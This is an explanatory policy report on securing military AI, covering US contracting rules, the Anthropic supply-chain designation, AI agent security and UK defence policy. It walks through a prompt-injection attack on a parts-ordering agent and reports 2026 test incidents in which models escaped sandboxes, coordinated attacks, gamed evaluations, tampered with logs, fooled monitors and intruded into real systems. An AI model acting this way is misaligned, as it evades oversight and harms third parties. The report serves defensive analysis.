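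The definition of covered technology includes any AI system that DoD acquires, along with its source code, its weights, details of the methods used to build it, the data used in its development, and the software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy. The evaluation software matters because an enemy who stole the test suite for a vehicle detector would learn which paint patterns the testers had tried and could look for one they had missed. Including the development data also helps with a problem in the RMF, where the authorization boundary may leave out pictures that a contractor labelled years earlier.

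A company is covered if it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with DoD. Congress wants the requirements tailored to each task, so a cloud company that only stores a detector's weights should not have to meet rules on labelling pictures.

Duties are harder to assign to suppliers that have no agreement with DoD. If the detector's developer hires another firm to label the pictures, that firm would have duties only if the new clause made the developer pass them on. The publisher of a free open-weight model also has no agreement with DoD. A contractor that hosts the model for DoD would not need to keep the public weights secret, but it would still have to protect its copy from tampering.

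A commercial vendor may run the same model weights for DoD and for the public. Someone who stole the public copy could use it to practise attacks on the military one, so guarding only the military copy would do little to keep the weights confidential. It would do much more to protect their integrity, because tampering with the public copy would not change the military one. DoD could require strict protection for every copy, but the vendor would then have to run much of its public business to military standards, and might give up the contract instead.

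In section 1513, Congress told DoD to give priority to the most highly capable systems that are likely to interest attackers. The strictest requirements for contractors that handle these systems must protect them to a level similar to that of national security systems. Congress did not define "highly capable", so a small classifier that identifies submarines might fall outside the top tier because it can do only one thing, even though it might interest a foreign navy more than any chatbot does. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 6601 of the same act directs NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, which could supply some of the missing detail.

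The secretary must also weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. This is sensible, because delaying a better air-defence model can leave forces less protected, but delay is much easier to measure than security. Suppose a rule would add two months to a delivery and cut the yearly chance that someone steals the model's weights from 5% to 3%. The contractor can document the two months from its schedule, but nobody can measure a two-point change in the risk of theft. DoD could reduce the resulting bias against new requirements by publishing its estimates of both the delay and the security benefit, and Congress asked for a transparent method of comparing competing requirements.

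Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that DoD had to give Congress only a status update, by 16 June 2026. No update seems to be public. The firm adds that CMMC, DoD's scheme for checking contractors' security, began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031.

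### The halt to CMMC

Congress wants DoD to build the AI framework as an extension of its existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. CMMC's Level 2 requirements track NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. Phase 2 of CMMC would have required many contractors to obtain a certificate from an outside assessor, starting on 10 November 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). On 13 July DoD suspended that requirement and began a 60-day review of CMMC (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

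*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors must still comply with SP 800-171 during the suspension, but that DoD relies on their self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments. Kirsten Davies, then the CIO, argued that the scheme had hit small and medium-sized businesses too hard and had measured compliance at a single moment. The review received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that over half supported the suspension. This is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for certification.

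Outside assessors asked how DoD would now know whether its suppliers follow the rules. Arrington (2026), a former DoD CIO, made a similar case in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, arguing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that DoD acted partly because businesses were struggling to meet the existing requirements. Both sides can cite this difficulty, which may mean that the requirements are too heavy or that many suppliers are insecure and should be checked.

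In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the scheme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Until DoD completes the reform, an AI framework attached to CMMC would mostly depend on self-assessment. A company that held the weights of a drone's classifier would vouch for its own security, which is much weaker than the protection national security systems receive. Section 1513 also allows DoD to put AI requirements directly into the purchasing rules without waiting for the reform.

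Even a fully working CMMC would only partly fit AI models. A contractor that trains a model on CUI may not know whether the weights count as CUI, and companies have already complained to DoD that its offices mark CUI inconsistently. CMMC also mainly aims to prevent leaks, so a contractor could pass an assessment while training on poisoned images. Davies criticized CMMC for ignoring the machinery on contractors' production lines, and much the same criticism would apply to how it treats the pipelines that train models. Davies also wanted continuous checks instead of occasional ones, which might suit a model that its developers retrain every month.

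### Two presidential memoranda

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave DoD, the director of national intelligence and NSA until 3 October 2026 to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risk and a set of standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The strategy had to include guidance setting baseline security practices for all the national security agencies. CNSS and the White House budget office had until 3 September to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems.

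None of these documents seems to be public. The agencies may still have met the deadline for the strategy and the test methods, because they only had to send drafts to White House officials, who review them before publication. Some of the test methods may also stay classified, in which case a small contractor without the right clearances couldn't read them to prepare a model for the tests.

NSPM-11 directs agencies, but it will also affect suppliers through their contracts. The president ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expect the policies to become contract requirements.

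A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), followed a week later. It reorganizes the protection of national security systems in general and barely mentions AI. It requires agencies to follow CNSS directives and makes NIST standards the minimum for these systems unless CNSS decides otherwise. This probably doesn't make NIST's planned AI overlays compulsory, since they are not standards. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) warns that the rules also apply to contractors that operate such systems for an agency.

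NSPM-12 lets the director of NSA issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears. If NSA learned that a popular language model contained a backdoor, it could order agencies to disconnect the model at once from their national security systems, including those run by contractors. The order would work only where staff knew they were running the model. Agencies must keep a yearly inventory of their national security systems, but it only has to include the number of systems, not the models inside them.

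The memorandum also makes the benchmark in section 1513 uncertain. CNSS had 90 days to review all its existing policies and instructions and another 90 to rescind or revise them where needed, a period that ends around 9 December 2026. The review includes CNSSI 1253, the source of DoD's baselines, so a contractor trying to work out what "similar" protection means would have to rely on a standard that CNSS may soon change.

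### Finding out what a model contains

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to cover what went into a model. For the vehicle detector, it might list the parent model and its version, each set of training pictures, the firm that labelled them, the training software, and the fingerprint of the finished weights. If investigators later found that a labelling firm had employed an enemy agent, a unit could search its bills of materials for that firm and withdraw the affected models.

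A joint information sheet on AI supply chains from the NSA and partner agencies, as described by the technology news site TechInformed, divides the chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The agencies advise organizations to quarantine outside data until they have tested it, prefer file formats that are safe to load, and keep a registry of verified model versions. They also suggest contract terms, such as a right to audit the vendor, continuity requirements and limits on the vendor's use of customer data for training. The sheet is only advice, so a vendor has to follow these terms only if it signs a contract that includes them.

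A bill of materials is a supplier's own statement about its product. The supplier can deliberately leave something out, or may not know that a data set contains false labels. For a language model trained on web text, the bill might list large collections of pages, but this would not show that a few hundred documents among them were poisoned. A bill of materials is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem elsewhere.

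According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Section 1532 of the defence act prohibits DoD from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, its affiliate High Flyer, and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary may grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism, so a lab could seek one to study a Chinese model for weaknesses.

A US company could download a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on maintenance manuals and sell it to an air base under an American brand. Any backdoor in the original model might survive the extra training. If the base enforced a ban on Chinese AI by checking the seller's address, it would miss this model, but a truthful bill of materials would name the original. A supplier's nationality is a rough guide to risk. It makes sense to exclude suppliers that a hostile government can compel, but a foreign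 agent could also poison a model made in California.

A Senate bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose more about their security (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell DoD who has access to their model weights and training, and report past sabotage, evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took without prompting. They would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of finding that they are material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

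These reports would give an authorizing official facts that testing the model cannot. An official who learned that thousands of a vendor's employees could copy the weights might assume that the enemy has them. The threshold is a weakness because a firm with a $5 million contract for a targeting classifier would not have to report a theft. As of October 2026, the measure was still a proposal.

### The power to change or disable a model

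A vendor can create risk even if no outsider attacks it. It may withdraw a model, alter it, or train the next version to refuse certain tasks. In NSPM-11, the president ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a model that troops rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Whether a vendor can cut off a model depends on who runs it. If DoD holds the weights on its own servers, the vendor may have no way to reach them. If the vendor runs the model, it can always switch it off, and a contract can only penalise it for doing so. A lawsuit would be little help to a headquarters that lost its translation model during a battle, so units that need a model in combat should hold a copy themselves or have a second supplier ready. Requiring approval for changes could also delay repairs, because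 a vendor that found a dangerous flaw at night would need permission before fixing it.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect this clause to DoD's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz, a former DoD official, questions what the country gains by giving up a leading AI company's technology.

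### The designation of Anthropic

DoD has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which allows DoD to exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, and under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

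The government's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that its contract terms amounted to a veto over military decisions. In his view, DoD would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In court, the government relied more on the question of trust than on any special access to Claude. It argued that Anthropic's public criticism, and an employee's question about one military use of Claude, gave reason to fear that the company might sabotage a future model.

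Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly and had offered to help DoD move to another vendor. It also submitted evidence that it cannot see DoD's prompts or access a model once DoD has deployed it. The deployed weights do not change, and any update requires replacing the whole model with a new version that DoD and its cloud providers have tested.

On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that nobody rebutted the evidence about access, and that the government conceded Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The court read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. It found that DoD had not explained why milder measures would fail. It also found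 that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had supplied the risk assessment, although DoD's own rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, but DoD remained free to buy from another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found sufficient grounds for DoD's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk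 Label*, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In April the same three judges had declined to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as financial and relatively contained. They were also reluctant to manage military purchasing during a conflict.

The two rulings reached opposite results, but both can stand because they apply different laws. DoD's restrictions on Claude therefore remain in force under § 4713. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and complained that DoD skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s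 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced whether it would do so when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The claim that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model is technically weak, at least for models that run on systems the company can't reach. The worry about future versions is much stronger, because a vendor could train a hidden behaviour into its next model, and research on backdoors gives little reason to think that DoD's tests would find it. But this is true of every vendor whose models DoD can't interpret, so the case against Anthropic in particular has to depend on whether DoD trusts the company.

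Supporters of the designation can argue that trust is a proper basis for choosing suppliers when testing can't settle the matter. They can add that a model may fail its users without sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A refusal during a battle would do more damage, though testers can look for refusals before they approve a model.

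Critics can answer that open disagreement is poor evidence of a plan for secret sabotage, since a saboteur would have good reason to stay agreeable. They can also point to the government's own conduct. Michael wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close", and according to news reports in April, NSA was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. These facts don't settle the matter, because an agency could use a supplier it distrusts to look for software flaws and still keep it out of command systems. But the Justice Department told the court that, under the § 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude as a tool to write software for national security systems, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This reading is harder to reconcile with a real fear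 of sabotage, because code written by Claude would be an obvious way to carry it out.

A designation takes the decision about whether and how to use a product away from the authorizing official. Under the ordinary process, an official could have allowed Claude to be used for drafting letters but not for targeting, and written those limits into the ATO. Two days after the designation, the CIO told DoD's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, regardless of task or test results.

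## AI agents and the limits of the system boundary

A limit such as "letters but not targeting" is fairly easy to enforce when a model only writes text for a person to read. It is harder to enforce on an AI agent, a model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools such as a search function, an email account or a purchasing system. A program around the model, called scaffolding, gives it a goal and some information. The model outputs an action, the scaffolding runs it and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

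The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the main allied advice on securing agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with NSA, CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies.

### What crosses the boundary

An authorizing official could draw a boundary around an agent's model, scaffolding and server, and every component inside might pass its assessment. The agent would still take in text from outside, including email from anyone who knows its address. Because it holds credentials, text that misleads the model can cause the agent to make a payment or delete a file. It may also call services run by companies the official has never dealt with. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results.

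Existing controls cover connections between systems, but on the assumption that somebody planned them. CA-3 in the NIST catalogue requires an organization to approve and manage its exchanges of information with other systems. A maintenance database might have three such connections, all known before the official authorizes the system. An agent with web access chooses its connections as it works, so the official may not know them all in advance.

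An agent can also do things that nobody specified, even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. Similarly, a military agent told to obtain hydraulic pumps by Friday might cancel another squadron's order to free up stock.

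The Assess Only process suits AI agents less well than it suits a vehicle detector, because evidence about the model alone leaves out much of an agent's risk. The same weights are nearly harmless with a read-only search tool but dangerous with access to a purchasing account. The authorization package should therefore also list the agent's tools and permissions, and the authorizing official should treat a new tool as a change to the system even if the weights stay the same.

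### From an email to a harmful order

Suppose an air base uses an agent to keep spare parts in stock. The agent reads suppliers' emails, checks stock levels and places orders of up to $5,000 without approval. An enemy breaks into a supplier's email account and sends the agent a routine notice about delivery dates. Further down the email, where a person would probably overlook it, the enemy adds an instruction to replace the usual brake seals with a similar part that doesn't fit the base's aircraft.

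The mail server finds no malicious code because the message contains only text. The scaffolding then adds the email to the model's input alongside the base's instructions. The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, and this time the model treats it as part of its task and sends an order from its own valid account. The purchasing system checks that the account may place orders and that the total is below $5,000, then accepts the order. The log shows an ordinary order, and staff at the base discover the mistake when a mechanic opens the box.

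Security specialists call an agent a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe such a case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

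### What the usual safeguards stop and miss

Under least privilege, the base could restrict the agent to approved suppliers, normal quantities and the base's own delivery address. This would block a purchase from a company that the enemy controls, but it would not block an order for the wrong seals, because an approved supplier sells them.

A stricter version splits the job between two agents. One reads the emails and can only fill in a form with a part number, a price and a date, while the other places the orders and never sees the emails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents by function like this, with strict controls on what passes between them. The form has no field for a hidden sentence, so the enemy can't give the second agent instructions. The first agent might still enter a false part number, but ordinary software can check that number against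 a list of parts that fit the base's aircraft. The design works without recognizing the attack, which is a large advantage because adaptive attacks have often beaten prompt-injection filters.

Separate identities limit how far an attack can spread. It would be easiest to let the agent log in as the supply sergeant, but it could then carry out a hidden instruction with all the sergeant's permissions, which might include approving payments. The allied agencies advise giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent that is missing from a registry. If the stock agent misbehaves, the base can disable its account while the sergeant keeps working. These measures would not stop the order for the wrong seals, because a cryptographic signature only proves which agent sent a request, and the genuine stock agent sent this one.

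Human approval would stop the order if the approver noticed the part number. If the agent proposes 200 orders a day and the sergeant spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 100 minutes, and few people would read the last fifty carefully. Requiring approval only above $5,000 saves time, but an enemy could then trigger 20 orders of $4,900 each, worth $98,000, unless the base also caps the daily total.

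If the approval screen shows the agent's own explanation, the sergeant may read that the manufacturer has discontinued the usual seal, a claim that came from the enemy's email. Showing the order beside the base's past purchases would be safer. The allied agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists human authorization of consequential actions as an option for policymakers. It covers AI tools for cyber defence, where a ten-minute wait for approval could do far more harm than it would with brake seals.

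Logging lets investigators trace the bad order to the email if the log includes the model's input and every use of a tool, though logging alone would not stop the order. An ordinary purchasing log would contain only the order. Full records grow quickly, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that much of the content may be repetitive or irrelevant. Rerunning the agent might not show what happened, because the same model can act differently on identical prompts.

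### Software, user or possible insider threat

The allied agencies describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, recommend building each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own identity, and warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. A different set of existing controls applies under each of these three views.

Controls on software mostly govern what an organization installs. The base can keep a list of approved programs, check that nobody has altered them (SI-7) and require tests from the developer (SA-11). These controls work for an agent's scaffolding and partly for its weights. They help less once the agent is running, because an approved program usually keeps its permissions until somebody changes them. The stock agent has the same code and weights before and after it reads the enemy's email, so an integrity check finds nothing wrong.

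Treating the agent as a user handles permissions better. NIST's catalogue defines a user to include a process that acts for a person, so the base can give the agent an account with limits and an expiry date. But many controls on users rely on training, signed agreements or fear of punishment, none of which applies to an agent.

Separation of duties also loses much of its value with AI agents. Requiring two people to approve a payment makes fraud harder because both must agree to cheat, but two agents built on the same model may both follow the same instruction hidden in their input. The allied agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Relying on several agents alone seems optimistic unless they use different models and see different inputs.

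An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will do harm, and the definition in NIST's catalogue includes harm done unwittingly. The stock agent fits this description, except that it is not a person. The usual precautions are narrow access, protected logs, a second approval for serious actions and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Monitoring is the weakest of these for agents, because insider threat programmes look for debts, grievances and changes in behaviour over weeks, while a single email can make a reliable agent harmful and the next can make it reliable again.

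The insider view is still the safest basis for setting permissions, because the other two views assume that an approved agent will keep behaving as it did when it was approved. The base would also need software controls to track which model it was running, and user controls to manage the agent's account. In their key practices on AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA go further, advising organizations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The events of summer 2026 support planning on that assumption for agents, although no base does so for its supply sergeants.

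### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days on its premises.

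Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used the board, and some 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary adds that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Isolation failed both around the test environment, which models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and between the sandboxes.

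Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. The two organizations it had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the access. A later search found a fourth case, from January.

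In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company realizing it. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time.

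In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because it believed the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, having learned more, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own written reasoning. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

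The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe, so an authorizing official should not assume that a vendor's tests would reveal one.

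Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not involve a faulty boundary. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Google and Meta also disclosed escapes from test environments.

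All of these were tests by developers and evaluators, not military deployments. Anthropic's models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the cyber safeguards of its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that orders brake seals has a very different task. The closest military equivalent might be a red team that uses an agent to probe a base's network, where a mistake about scope could lead the agent into the systems of a hospital or an ally.

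Two companies that specialize in this work wrongly believed that a test environment had no internet connection, and the model's instructions contained the same error. A security plan for a military agent could contain a similar error. An assessor can check by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, which takes a few minutes.

### The October 2026 guidance on incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA published the key practices in October 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan had already assigned NIST to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The ten voluntary practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy agents. NSA (2026) calls the guidance "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems at DoD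 and its contractors.

Several of the practices match failures from the summer.

| What went wrong | Whose test | What the agencies recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in separate sandboxes communicated | OpenAI | Restrict agents to intended channels and use infrastructure only once where possible |
| Nobody knew that an internet connection was open | Anthropic and Irregular | Allow only listed connections where possible, through a monitored gateway |
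| The instructions set no limits on where to look | Anthropic and Irregular | State the scope of the task and any restrictions |
| Nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened | Anthropic and Irregular | Monitor for unexpected activity and build a way to stop agents quickly |

The agencies also call for organizations to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Anthropic's later tests support this recommendation. They showed that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

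Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A military unit with hundreds of agents would have the same problem. It could reduce the risk of relying on AI monitors by having some of them ignore an agent's explanations and examine only its actions, such as which addresses it contacts.

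The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target an information system, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source because an agent has broken its operator's rules without being instructed to. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agencies count prompt injection as an instruction, so the order for the wrong brake seals would not primarily be a control incident. If the agent cancelled another squadron's order on its own, that would be a control incident. NSA's press release makes the distinction less clear by describing control incidents as actions outside the user's intent, which would include the brake seal order.

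The distinction affects what the base does next. After an injected instruction, staff should look for the sender and warn other bases that use the same supplier. After an uninstructed action, they should warn every unit that runs the same model. At first they may know only that the wrong part has arrived, so they need to save the agent's records before anyone restarts it.

Restarting an agent is a separate decision. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment first. Johnson reports that they also want executives to learn of the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or resume work. In DoD, the authorizing official would naturally decide for most agents, but a commander whose operation depends on an agent would also need to take part in the decision.

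Responsibility is less clear when a vendor runs the model. The base would hold the purchasing records and the vendor might hold the record of the model's inputs, so neither could reconstruct the incident alone. After a workshop in May, NIST listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

### Agents in DoD

Little is public about how DoD uses agents today. GAO examined agents, among other AI uses, for its October review. Two of the seven leading projects in the Department of War's January strategy are agent projects, one for battle management and decision support and the other for office work. GAO also reports that CDAO's policy branch is using interagency exercises to compare AI uses with existing DoD policy and find gaps. NIST's planned overlays for agents may eventually supply more specific controls.

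The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including NSA, advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. DoD's ambition to use them for battle management conflicts with that advice. The conflict is smaller if the agent cannot send orders or change records. An agent that only searches approved databases and suggests a plan to staff officers poses much the same risk as a chatbot.

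The allied agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. The air base could begin with an agent that drafts orders for the sergeant to place. If the drafts proved accurate for several months, the agent could start buying cleaning supplies by itself but still need the sergeant's approval for aircraft parts. A good record would be reasonable evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes on ordinary emails, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an email from an enemy, who may not have sent one yet.

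## British, NATO and Australian approaches

The British cyber agency helped write the advice on agents, but the UK Ministry of Defence does not seem to have published an equivalent of the tailoring guide. The ministry divides its rules on securing AI between JSP 936, its general directive on AI, and Secure by Design, its cybersecurity policy for all its systems.

### Security as part of dependability

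JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers projects from object detection in drone footage to language models for personnel work. The ministry defines dependability as how far users can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommendations, and its wording is more consistent than that of DoD's tailoring guide.

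The British Ministry of Defence treats security as part of reliability, one of its five ethical principles for AI. Teams must analyse reasonable threats to the development environment, the supply chain and the data, put safeguards in place, and tell the risk owner about any known vulnerabilities that remain. The analysis must cover inputs designed to mislead a model, so a launcher painted to mislead one is a security matter under British policy.

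Some of the British rules are stricter than the American ones. In Britain, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and teams must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher classification. DoD asks data owners to discuss the effect of combining data but sets no minimum classification for the model. British developers must also keep training, test and verification data apart, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. An intruder who removed launchers from the developers' test images would therefore still need access to the separate team's verification images.

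The directive gives much less detail on method. It lists no controls and does not specify how many attacks testers should try. The Ministry of Defence leaves most of the detail on security to internal policies, whose names it removed from the public version. The second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance, is not public. The ministry described the first part as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. Some have since appeared. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre with templates for model cards, which record one model's purpose, performance and limitations, and system cards, which cover the wider system around it.

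The directive excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the material they produce carries little risk. The exclusion depends only on a tool's output, regardless of what data the tool can read. An assistant that produces harmless meeting summaries may have access to every email in an account, and a planted instruction could make it leak them. Secure by Design should still apply to such a tool, because that policy covers all kinds of applications and services.

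### Who owns the risk under Secure by Design

British defence projects used to go through accreditation, a security approval that often came late in development. In May 2023 the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2023) announced that "the old MOD accreditation approach is stopping" and that project teams would own the cyber risk. JSP 936 makes the new approach compulsory for AI.

The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements*, a notice issued to suppliers in July 2023, sets out how Secure by Design works. For a vehicle detector, for example, the sponsor would first arrange a risk assessment and the appointment of a senior responsible owner (SRO), the official who answers for the project. The SRO publishes a risk appetite, the amount of cyber risk the project may carry. The delivery team then chooses a framework of controls, such as NIST SP 800-53, keeps a register that names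 an accountable owner for every risk, and reviews the risks at least every quarter. Before the detector handles ministry data or goes live, the team must demonstrate to the SRO and an independent cyber security assessor that the risks are within the appetite.

An American system cannot start operating until an authorizing official signs an ATO, but the British notice requires no equivalent signature. The assessor checks whether the team has followed the policy, but the notice does not mention any power for the assessor to stop the project. The SRO presumably could stop it, but is also responsible for delivering it, and so has a reason to accept more risk when the project is late. Ministry-wide statements of risk appetite limit how much risk the SRO can accept. DoD has a milder version of the same conflict, since it prefers authorizing officials from the organizations that own the mission.

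The ministry argues that teams who own the risk find weaknesses earlier, when they cost less to fix. DoD similarly criticised "snapshot in time" assessments when it announced its Construct. But the British policy proved hard to apply. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025), a February post, acknowledges that the policy "didn't completely answer the users' questions". The policy also did not end accreditation entirely, because the 2023 notice still allowed an SRO to have a team complete accreditation instead.

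The British rule on unresolved flaws looks stricter than the American one. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to address any non-conformance before the system handles ministry data, whereas an American official can sign an ATO with known flaws listed in the plan of action. But nobody can fully fix a detector's weakness to paint, so addressing a non-conformance must sometimes include restricting how people use the system or accepting the risk.

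Risk ownership is also more dispersed in Britain. One person might own the risk of poisoned training images and another the risk of a stolen drone, and some risks pass to a new owner when the system enters service. After a failure, an investigator could identify who owned each risk but might struggle to find anyone who had considered them together. The SRO is the obvious person to do this, because they are accountable for security throughout the system's life.

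Ethical risk has a separate approval chain under JSP 936. The ministry's main organizations can approve AI uses with minor or moderate ethical risk, and defence-wide committees oversee major cases. Severe and critical cases go to the second permanent secretary (a top civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organization has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. A minister could therefore approve a targeting aid without accepting its cyber risk, which stays with the risk owners. DoD's separate risk scores split responsibility in a similar way.

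### The code of practice and the European standard

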